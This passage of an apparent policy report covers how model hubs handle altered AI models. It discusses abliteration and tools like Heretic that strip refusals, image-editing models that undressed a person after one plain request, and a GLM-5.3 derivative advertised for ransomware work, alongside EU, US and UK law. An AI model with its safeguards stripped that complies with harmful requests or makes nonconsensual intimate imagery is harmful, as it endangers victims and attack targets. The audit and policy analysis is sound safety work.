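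People seem to prepare for bans. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, shortly before it banned models of real people. The next day, many Civitai models appeared on CivArchive. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. It seems at least as likely that archivists copied the models in bulk, since every CivArchive model in the study was a mirror of one from another hub. The number of new models on Civitai that met the study's definition hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

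The study's findings don't prove that Civitai failed to enforce its new rules. The study's definition of a harmful service combines the restrictions of seven hubs, so it includes models that their host hub allows. The largest group, 17,499 models for sexualised poses, falls in a category that neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts, according to the study's comparison of hub policies.

### An audit of demo apps

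Hugging Face also runs models for visitors. Its Spaces are small apps, mostly made by users, that let anyone try a model in a browser. Platform operators have much more control over these apps than over downloaded weights, because they can stop an app or check its output before the visitor sees it.

The research group AI Forensics examined these apps in the summer of 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report three separate studies:

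| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in code | A language model read the source code of popular apps that produce images or video | 3% checked their outputs, and none checked prompts or input images |
| Model capability | The researchers asked nine models behind prominent image-editing apps to undress a person in an AI-generated picture | Seven complied |
| User requests | The researchers ran their own image-editing apps for a week, recorded the prompts and returned only error messages | 73% of 1,081 different requests were sexual |

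For the first study, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-liked apps in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026, so the 3% figure describes popular apps, not all 1.5 million Spaces. It also covers only safeguards that the app's author wrote into the code, so it could miss apps that send requests to an outside service for filtering or use a model that refuses by itself.

The second study partly answers that objection, because it tested what the models would do. The researchers made one plain request of each model and didn't try to bypass safeguards, so the result probably understates what a persistent user could achieve. But nine models are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from 40% to 97%.

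The third study shows that people tried to misuse such apps. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or about 50 requests, targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their apps for sexual use. It may not be one, because they didn't record accounts, and a few persistent users who reworded their requests after each error message could have raised the share considerably.

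Bouchaud and Semenzin sent their findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of its feedback. A letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress raised the results with the company on 30 July.

Wang and colleagues found that safeguards were just as rare in downloadable image models. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their collection came with a standard filter for explicit images, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off. A filter the operator runs on its own servers would be harder to remove, but it would protect only people who use the model there.

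### The GLM-5.3 takedown

In the clearest case involving a language model, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong cyber abilities, in early October 2026. Its name described it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same account still offered another abliterated version without those words in its name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading this version, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to the uploader.

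Besides those two models, Stokel-Walker found others that their makers openly promoted for attacks. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative, from another account, described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said they had tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Without these other models, the simplest explanation would be that Hugging Face judges marketing, in which case an uploader could satisfy the rule by renaming a model, even if the weights were just as useful to an attacker.

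Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and not the others. It may act mainly on reports, and perhaps nobody had reported the rest. It may have been reviewing the others, or staff may have found something in the removed repository that the news coverage didn't mention. These explanations would require different remedies, and one removal isn't enough evidence to tell which is correct.

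Comparing how the removed model and its surviving sibling behave could narrow down the possible reasons for the removal. If both answered the same requests equally well, the decision can't have depended on what the models would do. Anyone who saved a copy of the removed model could still run that test.

### Why there is no removal rate

All these cases come from people who were looking for models that had stayed online. A model that Hugging Face removed within an hour would rarely make the news, and later researchers wouldn't find it. The cases show that Hugging Face has sometimes left clear violations online, even after learning of them, but not how often. Australia's online safety regulator reports that the company says it removes models that breach its policies (eSafety's *Hugging Face*), but gives no figures.

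Calculating a removal rate requires knowing how many models broke the rules and how many of those the operator removed. The first number is unknown for any large hub, because nobody has reviewed every model. A rate for reported models would be easier to calculate, but it would require the operator's records of reports, decisions and dates.

Public records cover only part of this enforcement. Hugging Face keeps a list of takedown requests from governments and companies, which had ten entries in November 2023. Gorwa and Veale found that it had removed another model of Xi, named after Winnie the Pooh, without any published request. They also found no sign that the company routinely discloses when it lowers a model's visibility.

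An outside team could follow a dated list of models and count how many disappear, but the count would mix removals by the platform with deletions by uploaders. The disappearance of the Triangle104 account, for example, doesn't show who deleted it. The team could get a better estimate by reporting a random sample of clear violations and recording what happened to each, but the result would apply only to models that someone reports.

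### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by early December, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia therefore didn't own the hub during any of the cases described here.

In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. Huang also said that Nvidia could help improve the platform's "safety" and its evaluation of models, but did not commit to any changes in moderation, such as more staff, faster decisions or a rule on abliterated models. Better evaluation could mean testing whether uploaded models still refuse harmful requests, or just adding benchmarks to help customers choose a model.

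The sale could also create a conflict of interest. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, so after the sale it would enforce rules on its own models as well as its competitors'. GitHub faced a similar suspicion in 2021, when it removed the code that attacked Microsoft Exchange. Microsoft had owned GitHub for about three years, and Gorwa and Veale attribute part of the anger among security researchers to that ownership.

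## Who is responsible for acting on audit results

Suppose an audit team tests the model behind the tutoring company's homework helper and gets the same result as in the earlier worked comparison: the model answers 36 of 200 harmful requests, while its parent model answers 8. The files contain no malware, and the model card names the correct parent. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone removed refusals deliberately or lost them by quantizing the model. The team sends its findings to the uploader, the developer, the hub, the company and a regulator.

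| Party | What it knows best | What it can do | What EU law requires after this finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | How it changed the model | Correct the card, repair the model or delete it | Probably nothing specific to lost refusals |
| Original developer | Its own training and safety tests | Confirm which files are genuine, release later models more cautiously | Probably nothing for a stranger's small modification |
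| Platform operator | Who uploaded the files and who has complained | Label, gate, demote or disable the repository | Process a legal notice and explain any restriction |
| Deployer | Who will use the model, and for what | Test it, filter its answers or replace it | Keep its own product within the law |
| Regulator | What companies and complainants report | Demand information, order corrections, impose fines | Enforce only the laws in its remit |

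None of them can repair every copy that people have already downloaded.

The original developer has the most influence before release. Casper and colleagues list measures it can take then, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, using training methods that resist later changes, and giving a few users early access. They also warn that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so these measures only make removal harder. According to the law firm Akerman, Google has acknowledged that abliteration is a familiar problem for every open model. Meta did not comment directly but referred to its policy of holding back models with "catastrophic" risks until it has reduced them.

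### What the Digital Services Act requires of a hub

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, treats a company that stores files for its users as a host. Most of what Hugging Face does fits this description.

Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user uploaded as long as it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or disable access to keep this protection. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowing.

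Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. The DSA therefore does not require Hugging Face to run a refusal test on every upload. Hugging Face may do so voluntarily, because under Article 7 a host does not lose its protection from liability merely for investigating in good faith. But if the investigation reveals something illegal, the host knows about it and has to act.

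Anyone can send a host a notice about content they consider illegal. Under Article 16, the notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and normally include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. For a model, the sender should add the commit and file hashes, because the uploader may replace the file before anyone reads the notice. The host must decide carefully, not arbitrarily, and tell the sender the result.

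Under Article 17, the host must also give the uploader reasons when it restricts content for being illegal or breaking the host's own rules. The explanation must cover the facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. This applies to demotion as well as removal, so a hub that lowers a model's visibility for breaking its rules must generally tell the uploader why.

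A platform larger than a small enterprise must also let both the uploader and the person who sent the notice complain about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months after it. The platform can't use software alone to decide these complaints, and either party can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

These rules also give auditors a reason to check detector flags before reporting them. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones. If a team forwarded thousands of unchecked flags as legal notices, the hub could stop processing its notices.

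The DSA's strictest duties, such as yearly assessments of the risks a service creates for society, apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face would have these duties only if the Commission designated it.

### Whether an audit flag creates knowledge

A host loses its protection if it ignores illegal content, but a model that refuses less isn't necessarily illegal. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law either in itself or in relation to an activity. However, no general EU rule requires a language model to refuse harmful requests. The audit team's finding of 36 answers out of 200 is important for the hub to know, but it doesn't show that anyone has broken the law.

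A notice also has to be clear enough. It creates knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Different findings would therefore have different effects:

| Finding in the notice | Does it create knowledge of illegal content? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers 18% of harmful requests, its original 4% | Probably not | Publishing such a model is not illegal in itself |
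| The uploader advertises an abliterated model for cyberattacks | Uncertain | The answer depends on purpose, intent and national criminal law |
| The file contains a known trojan | Probably | The host can confirm it with a scan |
| An app openly offers to undress people in photographs without their consent | Probably, since December 2026 | The AI Act prohibits offering such a system |

The second case is difficult because a 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for such attacks. The distributor must intend that someone use the program to commit an offence. An uploader's marketing could be evidence of both purpose and intent, which would give a hub a legal reason to treat a model named "for offensive cyber" differently from an identical one with a neutral name. But a court would first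 have to decide whether model weights count as a program, and whether a model that can also write ordinary software was adapted mainly for attacks. Few moderators could settle these questions without a detailed legal examination.

A hub can still restrict a lawful model under its own terms. Article 14 of the DSA requires the hub to explain its restrictions clearly and to apply them objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights. Hugging Face would therefore be in a stronger position with a written rule on altered models than if it relied on its general power to moderate content outside its listed categories.

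A language model that has lost its refusals is not illegal in itself, so a hub takes little legal risk by testing for this and learning the result. Fear of what a test might reveal is a better explanation for not testing image tools, because those tests are more likely to uncover something unlawful.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), normally its original developer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

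Under the guidelines' indicative test, a modification counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

An example shows how far abliteration is from this limit. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, while running a model takes about two. Consider a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

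original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

one third of that = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

To find the refusal direction, suppose someone runs 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the model:

finding the direction ≈ 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

That is 150 million times below the limit, and editing the weights adds comparatively little. An automated tool could repeat the process a thousand times and still be 150,000 times below. An ordinary fine-tune on ten million tokens would fall short by a factor of 500,000. The uploader would have to train the model on about five trillion tokens to reach the limit.

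Someone who abliterates a model therefore almost never becomes its provider under the compute test. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing the refusals of a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better than the compute figure. But an uploader could reasonably object that the published figure was the only part of the test they could check in advance.

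Becoming a provider would not oblige a modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model to restore its refusals. Providers of these models must mainly document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification and exempts many open-source models from some of the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk.

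### The ban on AI systems for intimate imagery

The EU has gone further with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act to ban certain systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

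A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider can also break it without that intention if the system's design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Someone who just uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

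This addresses a model's "potential use" more directly than the platform rules described earlier, because a test of the system's output can be evidence of a breach. The image-editing models that undressed a person in Bouchaud and Semenzin's test did so after one plain request, which suggests the outcome was easy to foresee and repeat. An authority would still have to examine the safeguards of each complete system. Bouchaud and Semenzin expressly draw no legal conclusions, and they collected their data five months before the ban applied.

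In July, Stan (2026) suggested in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. The adopted text covers any AI system, not just apps. Whether it applies to a hub depends on what the hub does.

- **Storing a model.** The law firm Cooley lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors among those the AI Act applies to. The ban's text places its main obligations on providers and deployers and doesn't create a separate duty for hosts. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. A page with nothing but weights may therefore fall outside the ban, although its preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses what corrections are reasonable.
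- **Hosting someone else's app.** A Space on Hugging Face has an interface, so it is much easier to call a system. Its author would normally be the provider. Hugging Face might still argue that it is only a host, but that argument is weaker when its own servers run the model.
- **Offering its own app.** If the hub develops an app and publishes it under its own name, it is the provider and needs adequate safeguards.

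The ban can also affect a hub indirectly, because a notice that clearly identifies a prohibited app may give the hub knowledge of illegal content under the DSA. The hub then has to disable the app or risk liability. Some uploaders, such as hobbyists who earn nothing, could argue that the ban doesn't cover them, because the Act defines placing something on the market as a commercial activity, even when the product is free.

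The original developer of an image model is responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee, but not for everything someone could do with the model after a significant technical modification. The regulation doesn't specify whether running a free, automated tool for a few minutes counts as significant. It would be odd to treat a change as insignificant just because it has been automated, but equally odd to ignore a change that almost anyone can make.

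None of this covers the homework helper, which produces only text.

The Commission responded cautiously to the findings about Hugging Face. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that it was examining them and had pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. When the ban took effect, the Commission announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of such apps, but didn't name Hugging Face. It supervises those four directly as very large services, while national authorities mainly supervise smaller platforms, so the omission doesn't mean that it has cleared the hub. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, and could use them to settle how the ban applies to hubs.

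### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the main protection for hosts is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU rule, this protection generally doesn't end when the host learns about the content, so a hub that ignored the audit team's findings could still be immune. Section 230 also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, so a hub can take down an altered model with little legal risk from the uploader.

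How far Section 230 protects a hub that hosts models is uncertain. An uploaded weight file looks like information from someone else, which favours the hub. But when the hub runs the model, the output is new text or a new image that no uploader made, and a victim could argue that the hub helped create it. A victim could also sue over the hub's own design choices, such as offering an image editor without a filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim of this kind against Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal cases.

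Newer US laws mostly concern images. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require them to remove the models that made the images. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering model hosts. It presumes a company is in breach if, more than 30 days after receiving evidence about a deepfake pornography site, the company still provides a service that enables the site to operate. A hub facing such a claim would probably argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

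Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would change the legal liability of hosts and deployers. One would repeal Section 230 after two years. The other, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue over defective AI systems, and could make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system. Under existing law, a US company that advertised its homework helper as safe for children without testing it could already face a claim for deceptive advertising.

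The United Kingdom has new offences for making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on them. A hub's liability depends largely on whether storing a tool that someone else uploaded counts as supplying it.

The UK's Online Safety Act also requires services with user-generated content to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content swiftly once they know about it. To treat content as illegal, a service needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the person's state of mind. A drop in a language model's refusals wouldn't be enough. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour deadline for removing AI-generated intimate images. Like the American deadline, it applies to images,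 not models.

### Proposals for stronger duties

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to intervene earlier. They argue that its rules act only after the harm, depend on victims to find and report images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms although most of the harm occurs on small sites. They propose:

- applying the ban to websites that direct people to nudification tools and to the misuse of open-weight models
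- due-diligence duties for hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars
- liability for failing to prevent abuse, modelled on British law
- investigations that regulators begin themselves, without waiting for a victim to complain.

Under British law, a company accused of failing to prevent an offence such as bribery or fraud can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. A hub's procedures might include checking new uploads against the hashes of banned tools or testing the most downloaded altered models. A duty to inspect every upload would be harder to reconcile with the DSA's rule against general monitoring.

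The evidence for these proposals is more about the harm than about hubs' role in it. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. They found live manipulated images of eight members, and found 22 members on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. These findings are a good argument for acting against such pages, but they don't show how many of the tools used models from Hugging Face, or whether removing those models would have stopped the tools.

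Proposals for language models are less specific. Akerman predicted in May 2026 that policymakers would revisit whether to control the distribution of open-weight models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses. Casper and colleagues mention enforced use policies, identity checks, incident reporting and the withdrawal of hazardous models, but their paper is about technical safeguards and doesn't assess whether these measures work.

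### The argument over hosting altered models

The case for restriction is that hubs make altered models easy to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free distribution is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers that different from offering the results to everyone. He wants "some conversations" with Hugging Face. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

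Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes that the potential benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model after its release, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same reporting.

Weidmann, who developed Heretic, rejects the idea that an altered model is made for harm, and told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann calls safety training "censorship" and, according to 何, attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Woodward acknowledges that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. GitHub, quoted by Akerman, similarly defends hosting tools like Heretic on the grounds that code with potential for misuse can have "educational value" and a net benefit for security.

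Neither Flick nor Weidmann offers a measurement that would settle the matter. Download figures don't show why people want a model, so Weidmann's claim about research is hard to check. Flick's conclusion requires weighing harms and benefits that nobody has counted. To make its decision, a hub needs to know how many people would give up a harmful plan if the hosted copy disappeared, and how much useful work would also stop.

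Abliteration can be quick. Akerman describes how a Financial Times journalist removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes, and how Weidmann did the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If it is that easy, removing one hosted copy will hardly delay a skilled attacker. Removal could still matter, because many people who would download a finished model would never run the tool. Editing a model with hundreds of billions of weights also requires expensive hardware, so a ready-made copy saves an attacker more trouble.

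The best argument for acting at the platform level is the platform's central position. In Sokhansanj's survey, a few accounts received most of the downloads, so reviewing those accounts would be far easier than finding every user. But restrictions would push some models to other sites, as happened after Civitai's ban. Restrictions could still help, because a model on an obscure site may reach fewer people, but the studies of Civitai didn't compare use before and after the move.

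A separate objection is that most of a detector's flags may be wrong. This is a strong argument against automatic removal, but a much weaker one against acting after a behavioural test and a person have confirmed the result.

Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like a middle path between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, and research on customising a model without removing all its safeguards. A security company, for example, might want a model that discusses malware but still refuses to help with biological weapons. An auditor could check this by testing each kind of harm separately. Such a model may be harder to build, because the directions that control different kinds of refusal have overlapping effects.

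### Choosing between labels, gates and removal

A hub's main options affect the two sides' concerns differently:

| Measure | Effect on casual misuse | Effect on research | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Small, and may attract some users | Almost none | A damaged reputation, which a correction can partly repair |
| Gate with unchecked details | Small | A short delay | Some lost users |
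| Gate with checked identities | Larger | Delay, loss of privacy and possible exclusion | Useful work stops or moves |
| Removal | Largest on that hub | Researchers must find or make another copy | The uploader loses the page and its audience |

Labels work best for an honest deployer. The label "Not for all audiences" would give the tutoring company very little information. A useful label would include the commit, the test date, the compliance rates of the model and its original for each kind of harm, and a link to the uploader's reply. It would leave users free to choose, which should matter to people who share Weidmann's view. But it would do almost nothing about the mass access that worries Woodward, and someone looking for an uncensored model could use it as a recommendation.

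The value of an access gate depends on who runs it. The uploader of one surviving GLM-5.3 derivative made users accept conditions while advertising how rarely the model refused. If the platform ran the gate and checked who applicants are and why they want the model, it could keep out more of the casual misusers and still admit security researchers. But the platform would also have to collect personal data and decide who counts as a researcher, which could exclude independent researchers. Such a gate is probably worth the trouble only for models with serious capabilities.

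Removal is appropriate for malware and illegal systems. The case for removing a lawful language model is strongest when tests show that it can help with serious attacks and that its safeguards are gone. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's research, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after someone removed its restrictions. Such a result is a much better reason to act than the word "abliterated" in the name of a small, outdated model. But removal only stops further downloads from that hub, and Flick's point about lost control applies to all copies already downloaded.

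A hub's response to an audit should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence and the model's capabilities. A detector flag alone justifies a private review. A confirmed loss of refusals in an ordinary model justifies a label, so the hub should label the homework helper's model. Checking users before granting access, or removing the model, requires further evidence that the model could cause serious harm. EU law does not require hubs to take any of these steps for lawful language models, so a hub would have to write them into its own rules.

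### The deployer's own check

The tutoring company can't treat a model's presence on a hub as approval. Hugging Face has no general duty to test the model's refusals, may never receive a notice about the model, and may decide that it breaks no rule. If the hub disables the repository, the copy on the company's server will keep running.

The company also has legal reasons to check. Under the AI Act, it is probably the provider of the homework helper because it built the AI system and offers it under its own name, even though someone else made the model. If the helper also evaluates pupils' learning for schools, it may count as high-risk and have to meet much stricter requirements, though Cooley notes that the 2026 amendments postponed these. The amended Act also requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but that requirement doesn't oblige them to test refusals.

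Liability for harm may matter more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable if a defect injures someone, including by causing medically recognised psychological harm. If the helper encouraged a pupil to self-harm, the company could be liable even though a hobbyist had weakened the model and might not be liable.

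Akerman advises organisations to find out which of their tools use open-weight models, who can change the weights on their own systems, and whether employees use unapproved tools that may contain altered models. It also recommends checking whether supplier contracts cover abliterated models. A contract could require the supplier to state the exact commit and file hashes, provide the results of a refusal test, and announce any change before it takes effect.

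Pupils reach the helper through the company's server and never receive the weights, so a filter that checks requests and answers on that server can work. The hub lacks this advantage because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off a filter supplied with it. Given the model's 18% compliance rate, the company could replace it or keep it behind a server filter. Either way, the company should repeat the test on the complete helper before pupils use it.
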